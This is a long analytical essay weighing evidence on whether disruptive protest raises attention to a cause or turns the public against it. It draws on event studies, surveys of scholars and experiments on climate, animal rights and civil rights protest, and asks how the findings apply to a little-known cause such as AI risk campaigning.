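If only the number of supporters counts, a big enough rise in awareness can make up for a steep fall in favour. Awareness quadrupled in the example, so the cause would have gained supporters as long as more than 15% of the 400 favoured it. But to keep the balance at +20, 52.5% of the 400 would have had to favour it, and the balance is negative whenever *f* is below half. Between 15% and 52.5%, the protest gains supporters but worsens the balance, so its defenders can correctly cite the first result and its critics the second.

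Attention can also worsen the balance without changing anyone's mind. If only 40% of the first 100 people had favoured the cause, and the same share of the 400, the balance would have fallen from −20 to −80 simply because more people had heard of it.

### The points in dispute

The two views differ on whether disruption draws attention to the issue itself, whether dislike of the protesters spreads to the cause, whether that dislike lasts, whether the issue would have gained attention without the disruption, and whether people new to the issue start with no opinions that affect how they see it. The answer to each question changes a number in the example.

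The 400 includes only people who know about the cause, and some people who hear about the protest won't learn what it was for. If 300 people hear that somebody blocked a road but only 100 of them learn why, awareness rises to 200 and the cause has 80 supporters rather than 160. The evidence conflicts even for climate change. Clara Vandeweerdt's research, described by the University of Copenhagen (2025), found that disruption made people rank the issue as more important. A German experiment with over 11,000 people, summarised on the research page *Pillar 2 political actors*, found that disruption reduced climate awareness.

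In the same way, *f* measures opinion of the cause, not of the people blocking the road. Suppose 80 of the 240 apparent opponents object only to the blockade and would back the demand if asked about it separately. The cause then has 240 supporters, as many as after the gentler introduction. A University of Bristol researcher who ran several experiments argues in The Week's *Just Stop Oil* that hating protesters doesn't affect support for their cause. But Vandeweerdt found that Danes who saw activists block a road in protest at new motorways became more likely to support the motorways.

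Awareness and dislike may also fade at different speeds. If people in the town remember the cause but stop being irritated, *f* could return to 60% and the protest would look as good as the doctor. If most people forget the cause but those who remember it still dislike it, 150 people could be aware of it and 40% of them in favour. That gives 60 supporters, the same as before the protest, and a balance of −30. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* reports that the initial backlash to animal rights protests does not last.

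Defenders and critics also differ over what to compare the protest's 160 supporters with. Defenders use the 60 it started from, and critics use the 240 that the gentler introduction might have won by reaching 400 people. At 60% in favour, that introduction would need to reach only 267 people to match the protest's support, and it would also produce a positive balance. But if the doctor was never going to speak, the fair comparison is with 60.

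The example also assumes that newcomers would have supported the cause as readily as the first 100 people did. Those 100 may have sought it out because they were inclined to agree. If none of the 100 changed their minds after the protest, the 300 newcomers split 100 in favour and 200 against. On the first-impression view, the protest caused that split. But the newcomers may already have had ideas about the cause, from films or from similar-sounding causes, and might have split the same way however they heard about it. In that case, any publicity would have revealed the same opposition.

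The totals would look the same if some of the original supporters had left in disgust and the newcomers had been friendlier to the cause. That would be ordinary backlash, and it would provide little evidence about first impressions. To distinguish backlash from a bad first impression, a researcher has to know who had heard of the cause before the protest.

### Recruits or a majority

A group of a dozen people that needs volunteers and donors should look at the number of supporters. Gaining 100 supporters helps it even if 200 other people now think badly of the cause, at least until those people organise against it. In British research on the animal rights group Animal Rising and the climate group Just Stop Oil, Kylie Fuller and Robb Willer found that disruptive actions with little obvious connection to the cause lowered support for the group but often brought it more coverage and donations.

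A campaign that has to win a referendum, or persuade politicians who fear losing votes, should look at the number of supporters minus the number of opponents. An extra opponent cancels out an extra supporter, so such a campaign is worse off when a protest creates an opponent who would otherwise never have heard of the issue.

It can be unclear which of the two a campaign needs. PauseAI argues that politicians have no reason to act on AI risk because no political constituency cares about it. A constituency could be a committed minority, which suggests judging a protest by the number of supporters it gains. But PauseAI's example is a member of the European Parliament who agreed with the group and said she could not act without public support, which seems to mean a majority. The protest in the invented town would have given her a larger constituency but also a stronger justification for not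 acting.

Some campaigners only want to get politicians to discuss the issue at all. The Climate Emergency Fund's *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* (2026) describes attention as a necessary condition for policy change. It quotes political scientists who think an issue can get onto the agenda without broad public support, although such support helps. The fund pays for protest, so it has an interest in this conclusion. If the conclusion is right, *a* matters more than *f* at the start. But the review also mentions studies in which protest had much less influence after the agenda-setting stage, and a cause that gets onto the agenda with 240 opponents still has to deal with them.

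### What protest scholars expect

In 2023, Social Change Lab asked 120 academics, mostly sociologists and political scientists, how effective disruptive protest would be for each of the four kinds of cause in the earlier grid of awareness and support. Apollo Academic Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023) reports the results for the two kinds of well-known cause, and Social Change Lab reports those for little-known, unpopular ones.

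Neither organisation's written summary gives a percentage for little-known but popular causes. However, 22 respondents commented on the question, and Apollo published their individual answers for all four.

| Kind of cause | All respondents: effective | The 22: effective | The 22: ineffective | The 22: no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known, popular (climate change) | 69% | 16 | 3 | 3 |
| Well known, unpopular (opposition to vaccination) | 30% | 10 | 9 | 3 |
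| Little known, popular (traffic safety) | not in the summaries | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Little known, unpopular (farmed animals) | 48% (42% said ineffective) | 12 | 7 | 3 |

Half of the 22 thought disruption would work for a little-known, popular cause. The figure for all respondents is probably lower, because the 22 were more likely than the whole group to call disruption effective in each of the other three rows. The gap was widest for well-known, unpopular causes, at 45% of the 22 compared with 30% overall.

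This gap in the evidence is awkward because a cause that people would favour if it were explained to them belongs in that row. The invented cause belongs there, and so does AI risk if campaigners are right that a pause is popular.

The answers do not clearly favour either view. Among unpopular causes, more scholars expected disruption to work for little-known ones (48%) than for well-known ones (30%), as the attention view predicts. Among popular causes, the pattern was reversed, and 16 of the 22 expected it to work for well-known ones and 11 for little-known ones. This may be because a popular, well-known cause has already persuaded the public and needs only to put pressure on the government, whereas a popular, little-known one could still lose public support. Colin Davis of the University of Bristol made the first half of this point, commenting that disruption could help a cause like climate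 change by shifting conversation to an issue on which people already agreed with the protesters. He thought an unpopular, well-known cause had nothing to gain from more discussion.

Others disagreed sharply. Colin Beck of Pomona College wrote that disruption may backfire when the public is already sympathetic, but "when the public is unaware, then disruption can increase attention". Michelle Beyeler of the University of Zurich rated disruption highly effective for farmed animals and highly ineffective for climate change, almost the reverse of the majority view. Seven of the 22 respondents gave the same answer for all four kinds of cause, so we can't tell from their answers whether awareness matters.

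Part of the disagreement comes from the survey question itself. Apollo Surveys defined "effective" as bringing about "overall positive outcomes", which could include policy, behaviour, awareness and support. Two scholars could agree on every number in the invented town and still give opposite answers, one thinking of the 160 supporters and the other of the 240 opponents. Pamela Oliver of the University of Wisconsin struggled to imagine an issue with high support and low awareness. Lisa Mueller of Macalester College called her answers very tentative because she wasn't sure what "disruptive" meant, and an anonymous colleague noted that the word might cover anything from blocking traffic to arson.

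The same ambiguity may explain why 45% of respondents agreed that disruptive climate protests cause a "backfire effect", although 69% thought disruption was effective for causes like climate change. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% held both views. Social Change Lab suggests respondents had different tactics in mind, some useful and some merely damaging. They may also have expected a protest to lower support and still do more good than harm. In an optional section on animal advocacy, which only 40 people answered, a much larger share expected disruption to backfire.

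(A second figure of 69% from the survey is easy to confuse with the one in the table. It is the share who called the strategic use of nonviolent disruption "quite" or "very" important to a movement's success, which made it the highest-rated tactical factor.)

The sample is not representative of protest scholars. Social Change Lab said in a comment on its announcement that it had listed about 100 academics whose papers it thought good or who edited leading journals. Just over half of them replied, and it asked them each to pass the survey on to two or three colleagues. More than half of the 120 respondents were therefore presumably invited by colleagues, whose views they may well have shared. Scholars who study protest may also be sympathetic to it, so Social Change Lab was right to ask respondents about their own activism and politics.

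Social Change Lab names the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent funders in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal, and the fund's review cites the survey in support of disruption. This connection does not make the survey's answers wrong, but the review and the survey should not count as two independent endorsements.

The survey would have measured only opinions even with a perfect sample. The questionnaire asked for "best guesses", and one respondent declined to answer the questions on backfire because experts don't know, "at least not in such a generalizable sense". The scholars' experience is also skewed toward famous movements. When asked for the most successful movements of the past 20 years, they most often named Black Lives Matter and the campaign for LGBTQ+ rights. Causes that stayed obscure after a blockade, or were ruined by one, leave much less to study. Social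 Change Lab found that Just Stop Oil's radical tactics raised support for more moderate groups, but it similarly warned that this effect might work best for large movements.

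## Whether disruptive protest makes people think an issue matters

Opinion polls that were already under way when a protest took place are better evidence than scholars' guesses, because researchers can compare answers from before and after the protest. Nearly all studies that use such polls are about climate change or race, which almost everyone had heard of before the protests began.

### How an event study works

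An event study compares people surveyed just before an event with people surveyed just after it. Suppose that for four weeks a polling company asks 100 people a day what worries them, and a blockade takes place halfway through. Of the 1,400 people it interviews before the blockade, 40% worry about the issue, compared with 43% of the 1,400 it interviews afterwards. If only chance decided who answered on which day, the two groups should be alike apart from the blockade, so the blockade is the most likely cause of any difference too large to be luck. Three points is not quite large enough, because two samples of this size would differ by at least that much about one time in ten even if the blockade had no effect.

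In *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*, Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández describe what can make it misleading to compare people interviewed before and after an event such as a protest. Something else in the news that week, such as a heatwave, may have made people more worried. Worry may have been rising all month, so people interviewed later would have been more worried even without the protest. Interviewers often finish one district before starting the next, so the two groups may live in different places.

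Activists also choose when to protest, which makes the effect of a protest hard to isolate. If they block a road because the government has just approved a coal mine, the mine rather than the protest may have worried people. A study also measures the combined effect of the protest and the reactions to it, such as a minister condemning the protesters and a newspaper responding to the minister. This is less of a flaw here than elsewhere, since protesters usually want a reaction.

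Researchers can check for some of this with placebo tests, in which they pretend that the event happened on an ordinary day and see whether they still find an "effect". At the conventional significance threshold, they should find one 5% of the time. Frese (2026), in *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs*, ran more than 45 million of these tests on surveys from 40 countries and found false positives at more than double that rate, mainly because of trends and changes in who was answering. A single result that is only just statistically significant therefore deserves some suspicion.

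Even a perfect event study compares a protest with no protest, which is the comparison defenders of disruption prefer. It can't show whether the local doctor in the invented town would have done better than the protest.

### Climate protests in Germany

Brehm and Gruhl (2024), in *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience*, used a year-round German household survey to study 17 protests between 2016 and 2020. Some were school strikes by Fridays for Future, and the rest were acts of civil disobedience by the anti-coal movement Ende Gelände and by Extinction Rebellion. The main sample was 24,535 interviews from the two weeks before and after each protest. After a protest, the share of people with any concern about the consequences of climate change rose by 1.2 percentage points. That increase is small, but 81% of Germans were already concerned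 in 2015, so the share had limited room to rise.

Concern rose by 1.6 points after civil disobedience and 1.0 after school strikes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Brehm and Gruhl found no group whose concern clearly fell, and concern rose even among people on the political right. This counts against the idea that confrontation puts people off an issue. However, Ende Gelände mostly targeted coal mines and power plants. Only one protest on the list blocked roads, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when activists disrupt ordinary people's commutes.

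The effect seems to have lasted at least a month. It was clear in the first two weeks and again in the fifth and sixth, but less clear in between. The analysis found no effect for made-up protests. Brehm and Gruhl also checked nine other worries, and only worry about crime rose significantly, by 1.1 points, almost as much as concern about climate change. With nine checks, it would not be surprising for one to be significant by chance. But Brehm and Gruhl suggest that news of protesters breaking the law may have made viewers think about crime as well as climate change.

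The survey asked people how concerned they were about climate change but did not ask them to rank it against other problems. The change came from people moving out of the "not concerned" group, with no clear rise in the share who were very concerned. A German who went from no concern to a little would count towards the 1.2 points but might still put climate change near the bottom of a list of problems.

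Streyczek (2025), in *Disruptive Activism and Environmental Policy Support*, used the same household survey to study Last Generation, a group that did block commuters, usually with about ten protesters. He compared changes in areas that had a protest with changes over the same days in areas that had none, which removes the effect of national news. He left out any protest that had another in the same area within two weeks, leaving 29 protests from 2022 and 1,068 people interviewed near them.

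He found no significant effect, but his estimate is too imprecise to show that the blockades did nothing. The share of people who worried a lot about the climate rose by 3.2 points, and the true change could be anything from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 12. Brehm and Gruhl's figure of 1.2 points is well within that range. The design would also miss any effect that spread through national television, because people in the comparison areas were watching it too.

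Streyczek's more useful finding is that worry about the climate and support for the Green Party rose briefly on the day *before* the protests. Last Generation rarely announced its blockades, so people could hardly have been reacting to them. He suspects that environmental news in certain cities stirred up residents and activists at the same time. The rise was barely statistically significant and might be noise, but if he is right, some of the effects that other studies attribute to protests may have been caused by the news the protesters were responding to.

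### Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil

In April 2019, Extinction Rebellion blocked five road junctions in central London for ten days, and police made more than 1,000 arrests. In *Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom*, Kenward and Brick (2024) followed a national sample, with 832 people before the protest, 540 during it and 442 afterwards. The share who had heard of the group rose from 9% before the protest to 48% during it and 50% afterwards.

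This is the best figure in support of the view that disruptive protest raises attention. Two-fifths of the country learned a group's name within two weeks and still remembered it a few weeks later. But they already knew about climate change, so the figure shows increased awareness of the group rather than the issue.

Environmental concern rose slightly and was still up three to six weeks after the Extinction Rebellion protest ended. It rose no more among people who had just learned of the group than among people who still hadn't heard of it, which would be surprising if the protest had caused the rise. Kenward and Brick mention the school strikes and a widely watched David Attenborough documentary as other possible causes.

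They also cite separate polls in which people chose the three most important issues facing the country. The share choosing the environment rose from about 17% just before the protest to about 27% after it. This is a large change in a direct measure of salience, and they think its timing suggests that the protest caused it. They may well be right, although the same rival explanations apply. Extinction Rebellion paid for the study and Kenward took part in the protest, but they published the data and registered most of their analysis plan before running the tests.

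Just Stop Oil was much smaller and lasted three years. It wanted the British government to stop licensing new oil and gas projects, a subject few people had strong views on. Licensing is probably the closest to an obscure issue in this research, although it is part of the well-known issue of climate change.

In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (2026), Berglund, Davis and Finnerty counted newspaper articles that mentioned oil or gas licences. The number rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, following a surge in coverage of Just Stop Oil. Coverage of licences fell when the group became less active. They concluded that Just Stop Oil had helped to make licences a salient issue.

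"Salient" here means that newspapers were covering licences and politicians were talking about them. Berglund and colleagues had no poll on how important the public thought licences were. It is also unclear whether the protests caused the coverage, because the Conservative government was renewing licences that summer and Labour opposed it, which would have made news anyway. Berglund and colleagues accept that they haven't proved cause, but they doubt that it was coincidence, partly because ministers kept bringing up Just Stop Oil, with one calling Labour the group's "political wing".

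In late July 2023, Berglund and colleagues surveyed an unrepresentative sample of 250 people. They found that 83% had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 people could describe its demand reasonably accurately. National concern about climate change was already high and hardly changed during the campaign. Support for a ban on new licences fell between May and July 2023, while coverage was increasing, but had recovered by early 2025. The fall came mostly from Conservative voters. Berglund and colleagues attribute it to the government's arguments rather than the protesters, since most people didn't know that the protesters wanted a ban.

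As coverage of the group grew, articles also became less likely to state its demand. In April 2022, 19 of the 27 *Guardian* articles that mentioned the group stated its demand clearly. In June 2023, 2 of 34 did, even though the newspaper was fairly friendly to the group. By then many of the articles were about how to stop the group, or about an England cricketer carrying one of its activists off the pitch.

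### Searches, salience and opinions

People can look up an issue without thinking it important. Someone who passes a protest about AI and extinction might search for the topic out of curiosity and still tell a pollster that the country's biggest problem is prices. Studies of searches therefore tend to make protest look more powerful than studies of opinion do.

Hussain, Shamsi and Sinha (2024), in *From Streets to Ballots*, found that American climate protests were correlated with more searches about climate change and more coverage of it, even after they removed stories that mentioned protest. This suggests that some of the attention reached the issue itself. The coverage result is only a correlation, but they tested the effect on searches more rigorously by using rain, which keeps protesters at home and is unrelated to the week's political news. Protests on wet days had less effect on searches.

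*Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (Gethin and Pons, 2024) is the broadest study, covering 14 waves of protest from 2017 to 2022, including the Women's Marches, the March for Our Lives against gun violence and Black Lives Matter. Most of these protests were marches rather than blockades, so the study is evidence about protest in general. It also looks separately at six movements that organisers planned well ahead and that no single event triggered. It expresses changes in public opinion in standard deviations, a unit that makes different measures comparable.

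| | All 14 movements | Six planned movements |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets about the issue | +0.9 | +0.6 |
| Google searches | +1.7 | +0.7 |
| Naming the issue as one of the country's three biggest problems (first month) | +0.15 | +0.05 |

Tweets and searches returned to normal within two weeks. The effect on salience faded over three or four months. For the planned movements, it faded within one month, and Gethin and Pons treat it as close to zero. If 5% of people normally named an issue, an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would add about three percentage points, and an effect of 0.05 would add about one.

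Opinions changed least. Gethin and Pons tracked answers to dozens of policy questions and found almost no change, except after a police officer killed George Floyd in 2020, when views on race became more liberal and stayed so for some time. Even then, they can't fully separate the effect of the protests from that of the killing, which was a focusing event (a sudden, visible event that draws attention to a problem) and might have changed minds without any protests.

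Gethin and Pons think the planned movements had weaker effects because they were also much smaller, with about 600 protests each compared with 1,800 for the others. They disagree that focusing events change opinions and protests merely accompany them. But size can't be the whole explanation, because more than four million people joined the first Women's March and its aftermath, and it changed opinions no more than the rest did.

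The share of people who gave a definite opinion, rather than answering "not sure", matters more for an unknown cause than for the familiar ones they studied. About three weeks after a movement began, that share was up by around one percentage point, though the rise was much less clear for the planned movements. If protest does get people to form views, it seems to do so slowly and for very few of them, at least on subjects this familiar.

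### Black protest in the 1960s

The largest known rise in an issue's salience during a protest movement came in 1963. In December 1962, about 5% of Americans named civil rights as the country's most important problem. By mid-1963, after the Birmingham campaign, 48% did. The figure then fell almost as fast as it had risen.

Grossmann, in *racial protest violence and backlash*, interviewed the political scientist Omar Wasow about his study of this period. Wasow argues that protesters can get an issue into the news, which he calls agenda seeding, and that their tactics influence what the stories are about. When nonviolent protesters meet police violence, he expects heavy coverage focused on their rights. When protesters use violence, he expects stories about disorder, even if the police are violent too. Peaceful protests that meet no violence should get sympathetic coverage, but less of it.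 One reporter found a peaceful picket line in Hattiesburg, Mississippi, dull because "blood and guts are news".

To test this, Wasow collected about 275,000 front-page headlines from seven newspapers between 1960 and 1972. Headlines about civil rights rose and fell with nonviolent protest by Black Americans, while headlines about riots rose and fell with violent protest. Public concern followed the same pattern. The share of people who named crime and disorder as the top problem reached about 41% in August 1967, during a summer of urban unrest. Nonviolent protest also helped to predict later headlines and speeches in Congress about civil rights, so the protesters were not just following politicians' lead.

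He then looked at votes, using support for the Democrats as a proxy for sympathy with Black Americans' demands. He compared counties that had a protest within 100 miles during the two years before a presidential election with similar counties that did not. In counties that were at least 90% white, nearby nonviolent protest raised the Democratic vote share by about 1.6 percentage points, while nearby violent protest lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

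Places with violent protest may have differed from other places in ways that also affected voting, so Wasow, like Hussain and colleagues, used rain, in his case to predict where violence broke out. After an assassin killed Martin Luther King on 4 April 1968, there were 137 violent protests, nearly all within a week, and fewer took place where it rained. Wasow estimated that the violence lowered the Democratic vote share in mostly white counties by between 5.6 and 7.9 points that November. Rain in the days before the assassination, or later in April, had no such connection with the vote. This check is convincing because it suggests that rainy counties were not simply more Democratic. In 10,000 simulations of the election without the assassination and the violence that followed, the Democrat Hubert Humphrey beat Richard Nixon about three times in four.

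The successful protests in this study included disruptive sit-ins and marches, so it doesn't prove that disruption backfires, although people sometimes cite it that way. Blockades and hunger strikes belong in the same category. But civil rights leaders chose Birmingham and Selma partly because they expected the local police to react brutally on camera, and protesters outside an AI company can't count on that. Ryan Enos, a political scientist who found that violent protest in Los Angeles moved some voters in a liberal direction, told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that racial politics had changed too much since the 1960s for easy comparison.

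### Whether this applies to an unknown issue

Civil rights had low salience in America in 1962, but hardly anyone there was unaware of segregation. Every other issue in these studies was also widely known, except perhaps oil and gas licences. This is partly because pollsters seldom ask about an obscure issue until it has become news, so researchers usually have no earlier polls to compare with.

There is a good argument that protest should do more for an unknown issue, because concern has more room to rise. Brehm and Gruhl found larger effects when fewer people were already concerned, with the effect about 1.4 points larger for each ten points lower in prior concern. In Walgrave et al.'s study, Belgians likewise changed their minds most about defence, the subject they had cared about least.

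The German figure can't safely be extended to issues that concern few people. Weekly concern in Germany was almost always above 65% during the study, so the effect at much lower levels is unknown. If the same linear trend held for an issue that concerned only 10% of people, a single protest would raise concern by about 12 points, which is hard to believe. The unconcerned Germans had also heard of climate change and were unmoved by it, whereas the passer-by has not yet heard of the issue.

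The opposite argument is that journalists can't connect a protest about an unknown issue to something readers already know. A reporter at the London road junctions could write "climate protesters" and readers would know roughly what they wanted. At the AI company's door, a reporter has to explain the issue in the same few lines or leave it out. An editor may decide that a dozen people with a strange complaint aren't worth covering.

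The event studies mostly don't measure whether a protest gets news coverage in the first place. Brehm and Gruhl included a protest only if it had appeared on the evening news of one of Germany's two main public broadcasters, the larger of which reached nearly 12 million viewers. Their average effect therefore excludes protests that didn't get this national coverage, and getting it may be the hardest part for a small group with an unfamiliar cause.

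Just Stop Oil's experience partly supports the pessimists. After 16 months of exceptional publicity, very few people in the survey knew what it was asking for. But its name alone told them that it was against oil, and even that much awareness might help an unknown cause. Someone who can repeat only "They think AI could kill everyone" has a crude idea of AI risk, but is now aware of it.

The two arguments may be about different measures. Awareness can plausibly jump after a well-covered protest, as it did for Extinction Rebellion, and an unknown issue has the most to gain. Salience seems harder to raise. The clearest rises came with police violence in Birmingham, a killing in Minneapolis, or ten days of blocked junctions in a capital city, and newspapers began covering oil and gas licences seriously once the main parties were fighting over them. A dozen people protesting outside a building,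 on a day when nothing else has happened, would probably not change what passers-by name as the country's most important problem.

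## Whether dislike of protesters spreads to their cause

Suppose a Danish driver reads that climate activists have blocked a road to protest against new motorways. She may dislike only the blockade. But she could also come to dislike the activists, then decide that Denmark needs the motorways, and end up caring less about climate change. People who hold the attention view expect most readers to stop early in this chain, while those who hold the first-impression view fear that readers who know nothing else about a cause will end up caring less about it.

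"Backlash" can refer to several of these reactions, which do different amounts of damage. Backlash against the group reduces its donations and volunteers. Backlash against the demand makes the motorways more likely. Backlash against the issue harms everyone who works on climate change, including people who have never blocked a road. Berglund and colleagues make a similar distinction in their study of Just Stop Oil. In their polling, only 16% of the British public had a favourable view of the group, while 82% agreed that climate change was an important issue.

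Those figures can't show whether concern would have been even higher without the protests. Experiments are better at showing the effect of protests because researchers randomly choose which protest each person reads about, so a clear difference in answers afterwards almost certainly comes from what they read.

### From the tactic to the group

Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), in *The Activist's Dilemma*, ran six experiments with a total of 3,399 participants, according to the psychology site Psyciencia. The protests were about animal rights, abortion and opposition to Donald Trump, among other causes, and the extreme ones involved actions such as blocking highways or vandalising property. In all six experiments, participants supported a movement less when its protesters behaved more extremely, because they identified with it less. In the last three, they identified with it less because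 they thought the extreme actions were immoral, which weakened their emotional connection to the movement.

Climate protesters get the same reaction. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments by Jarren Nylund and colleagues, one with 178 Australian psychology students and one with 511 British adults. Some participants read about a peaceful rally, and others read about activists who blockaded and spray-painted a property. In both experiments, people judged the blockaders more immoral and supported them less. The result was the same whether the target was a fossil fuel company's headquarters or a place where ordinary people shop, which the researchers had not expected. If that is true of other causes, blockading an AI company may be no more popular than blockading a department store.

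In *Worth the Risk?*, Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025) isolated the effect of the blockade itself. They gave 1,698 people in Germany an invented newspaper report about a climate protest near the transport ministry in Berlin. In one version the activists stood in a park beside the ministry, and in another they blocked the street next to it. On a scale from 1 to 11, support for the action averaged 8.0 for the park and 5.9 for the street. In a third version a driver used force against the protesters, but unlike the police violence in Birmingham, this did not increase support (5.6).

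The chain broke at this point, because readers' feelings about climate activists, including Last Generation, were the same in all three versions. One reason may be that Germans had already seen a great deal of Last Generation on the news. Of the people who read about the park, 23% later said that the activists had blocked the street. A short report was unlikely to change such a firm picture of what climate activists do. (The sample was also mostly male and leaned left, although the results were similar in the groups it under-represented.)

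Dislike can also start with the cause or the group and spread to the tactic. Mannoni (2026), in *Mona Lisa is not smiling anymore*, cites an Italian poll from February 2024 in which 22% of people supported climate activists and 77% supported farmers, who were blocking roads at the time. The climate campaign had gone on longer, which may explain part of the gap, but many Italians probably forgave the farmers' roadblocks because they already sympathised with the farmers. The passer-by outside the AI company has no opinion of the cause that could make him more or less forgiving.

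### From the group to the demand

Experimental results conflict most on whether dislike of protesters spreads to their cause. In five of the six experiments by Feinberg and colleagues, dislike of extreme protests also reduced support for the movement's central cause, largely regardless of people's politics or earlier views on the issue.

The strongest evidence that dislike spreads comes from France. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports an experiment with a representative sample of 8,001 people on reactions to a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport and damage to infrastructure. Compared with a control group, people who learned of the extreme actions were less supportive of the activists, less willing to join the climate movement and less supportive of policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. These declines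 were larger for more extreme actions.

The Danish driver's case comes from an experiment by Clara Vandeweerdt, described in the University of Copenhagen's *The Paradox of Climate Protest* (2025). Some participants read a news article about a disruptive protest before answering questions, while others only answered the questions. One article was about the Danish blockade and another about activists who interrupted a televised snooker match in Britain. Readers became more negative about the activists' demands, though Vandeweerdt calls this backlash small.

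In Germany, dislike of protesters does not seem to have spread to their demands. Joly and colleagues' readers supported the activists' demands about equally, whether or not the activists had blocked the street. Schürmann's *How Confrontational Protest Shapes Public Opinion* reports two experiments in which blockades and attacks on artworks reduced sympathy for the climate movement but did not change support for its policies. The loss of sympathy came mainly from left-leaning people, since right-leaning people had little sympathy to begin with.

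The most realistic experiment, described in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, even found a gain in support. Vandeweerdt and a colleague collected every mainstream British news article about a disruptive environmental protest from the two years up to October 2025, then picked 100 at random, with widely read articles more likely to be chosen. Each of 2,573 people read one article, and another 649 read none. In the preliminary results, support for three environmental policies was 47% among people who read nothing and 3% higher among readers. A simple comparison of groups this size could be off by about four points in either direction, so the result probably depends on a more sensitive analysis, and it would be unwise to rely on it heavily.

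The findings may conflict partly because researchers asked about different policies. Vandeweerdt asked Danes about new motorways, which the activists had blocked a road to stop. Most of the British articles were about Just Stop Oil, but the only policy the researchers name, ending sales of new petrol and diesel vehicles by 2035, was not the group's main demand. Someone annoyed by a protest may turn against what the protesters want and still support a related policy.

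The French result doesn't fit this explanation as well, because support fell for climate policies more generally. But the French experiment included damage to infrastructure, which is probably more extreme than most of what British readers saw. The French experiment was also large enough to detect small effects. Joly and colleagues had fewer than 600 people for each version of their report, so they could have missed a small fall in support for the demands.

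### From the demand to the issue

People who turned against the demand did not usually stop caring about the issue. The readers in Vandeweerdt's experiment were 10 to 19 percent more likely than the control group to name climate change as a major issue, and they were just as concerned about it and just as willing to act. She stresses that the gain in attention was much larger than the backlash. Even so, the protests may not have helped, because extra attention to an issue may do little for a demand that fewer people now support.

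In the trial of 100 articles, 13% of people who read none of them named the environment as one of the country's top problems. Among readers, the figure was "increased by 13%", which could mean a rise to 26% or to just under 15%. A rise to 26% is more likely, because the researchers put the result outside the margin of error, and a rise of less than two points would probably be within it. The articles had no measurable effect on concern about climate change.

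The trial did find one subtler harm. Among people who read nothing, 54% agreed with the statement "I see myself as an environmentalist", and people who read the article were 5% less likely to agree. The researchers suspect that many of them meant that they were not like the environmentalists in the article. People who moved away from the label most also gained least in support for the policies, so some of the dislike of the protesters may have spread to the policies but been outweighed by the article's other effects.

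Nylund's British participants became more concerned about climate change, and more inclined to act on it, after reading about the blockade than after reading about the rally. He suggests that people separate climate activists from their cause more clearly than they do activists in other movements. He also suggests that climate change may now be so widely recognised that people support action even if they dislike the protesters.

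Mannoni's experiment in Italy found no clear change in support for the cause in either direction. Half of her 1,004 participants read a real news report, with a photograph, about activists throwing soup at the *Mona Lisa*. More than four in five readers disapproved of the protest. But they were about as worried about climate change as people who hadn't read the report, and about as willing to sign a petition or vote for a green party. Mannoni also gave participants a €1 bonus that they could keep or donate to an environmental organisation, which is a useful test because donating meant giving up money rather than just answering a survey question. Reading the report made no clear difference to how many donated.

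Her sample was too small to rule out modest effects. Readers who approved of the protest or weren't sure about it were more worried about the climate than the control group. She takes this as a sign that such protests may energise sympathisers. A simpler explanation is that readers who didn't object to soup being thrown at the *Mona Lisa* were already more worried about the climate.

The main exception to this pattern is the German experiment with over 11,000 people, in which disruption reduced climate awareness.

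### Whether moderate groups gain or lose

Dislike can also spread to groups that share the cause but had nothing to do with the protest. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this with invented groups. In its animal rights experiment, 1,116 Americans read about an activist group. Some read that it held marches and teach-ins, while others read that it blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over meat trucks and sometimes advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second group, which held peaceful demonstrations. A similar experiment with 1,656 people used climate groups, with radicals who damaged property and threw stones at the cars of fossil fuel companies' employees.

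| Support for the peaceful group | After reading about moderate tactics | After reading about radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights (out of 7) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Climate (out of 100) | 69.3 | 73.2 |

The peaceful group seemed less radical by comparison, so people identified with it more, but the gain was small. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics lowered support for the group that used them by almost a full point, about four times as much as they raised support for the peaceful group. Radical aims, such as ending all use of fossil fuels within a year, made little difference to support for the peaceful group. Radical tactics did not reduce people's willingness to eat less meat or their support for climate policies.

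Simpson and colleagues warn that their method may favour this result. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which makes the contrast obvious. People might lump the groups together if the gap were longer, as it would be for a passer-by who hears a worried professor a month after the blockade.

Other experiments have not reliably found the same benefit. The French experiment found no gain for a moderate climate group, and Joly and colleagues found none for Fridays for Future. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, tested two disputes using fake newspaper articles. Radicals raised support for the moderates in a dispute over cuts to sustainable catering at a British university, but in one over fracking in the United States they only lowered support for themselves. A systematic review by Chamberlain and Madsen, summarised in the University of Hamburg's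 *Study of the month*, found that radical groups usually either help or harm moderates, which makes the French and German null results unusual. It also found that harm is more likely when the radicals are violent.

The best evidence from a real protest comes from the M25, the motorway around London, where Just Stop Oil activists stopped traffic for five days in November 2022 by climbing onto the gantries above the road. Social Change Lab had the polling company YouGov question the same 1,415 people before and after. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reports that support for Friends of the Earth, a long-established environmental charity, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and support for its goals from 50.4% to 53.7%.

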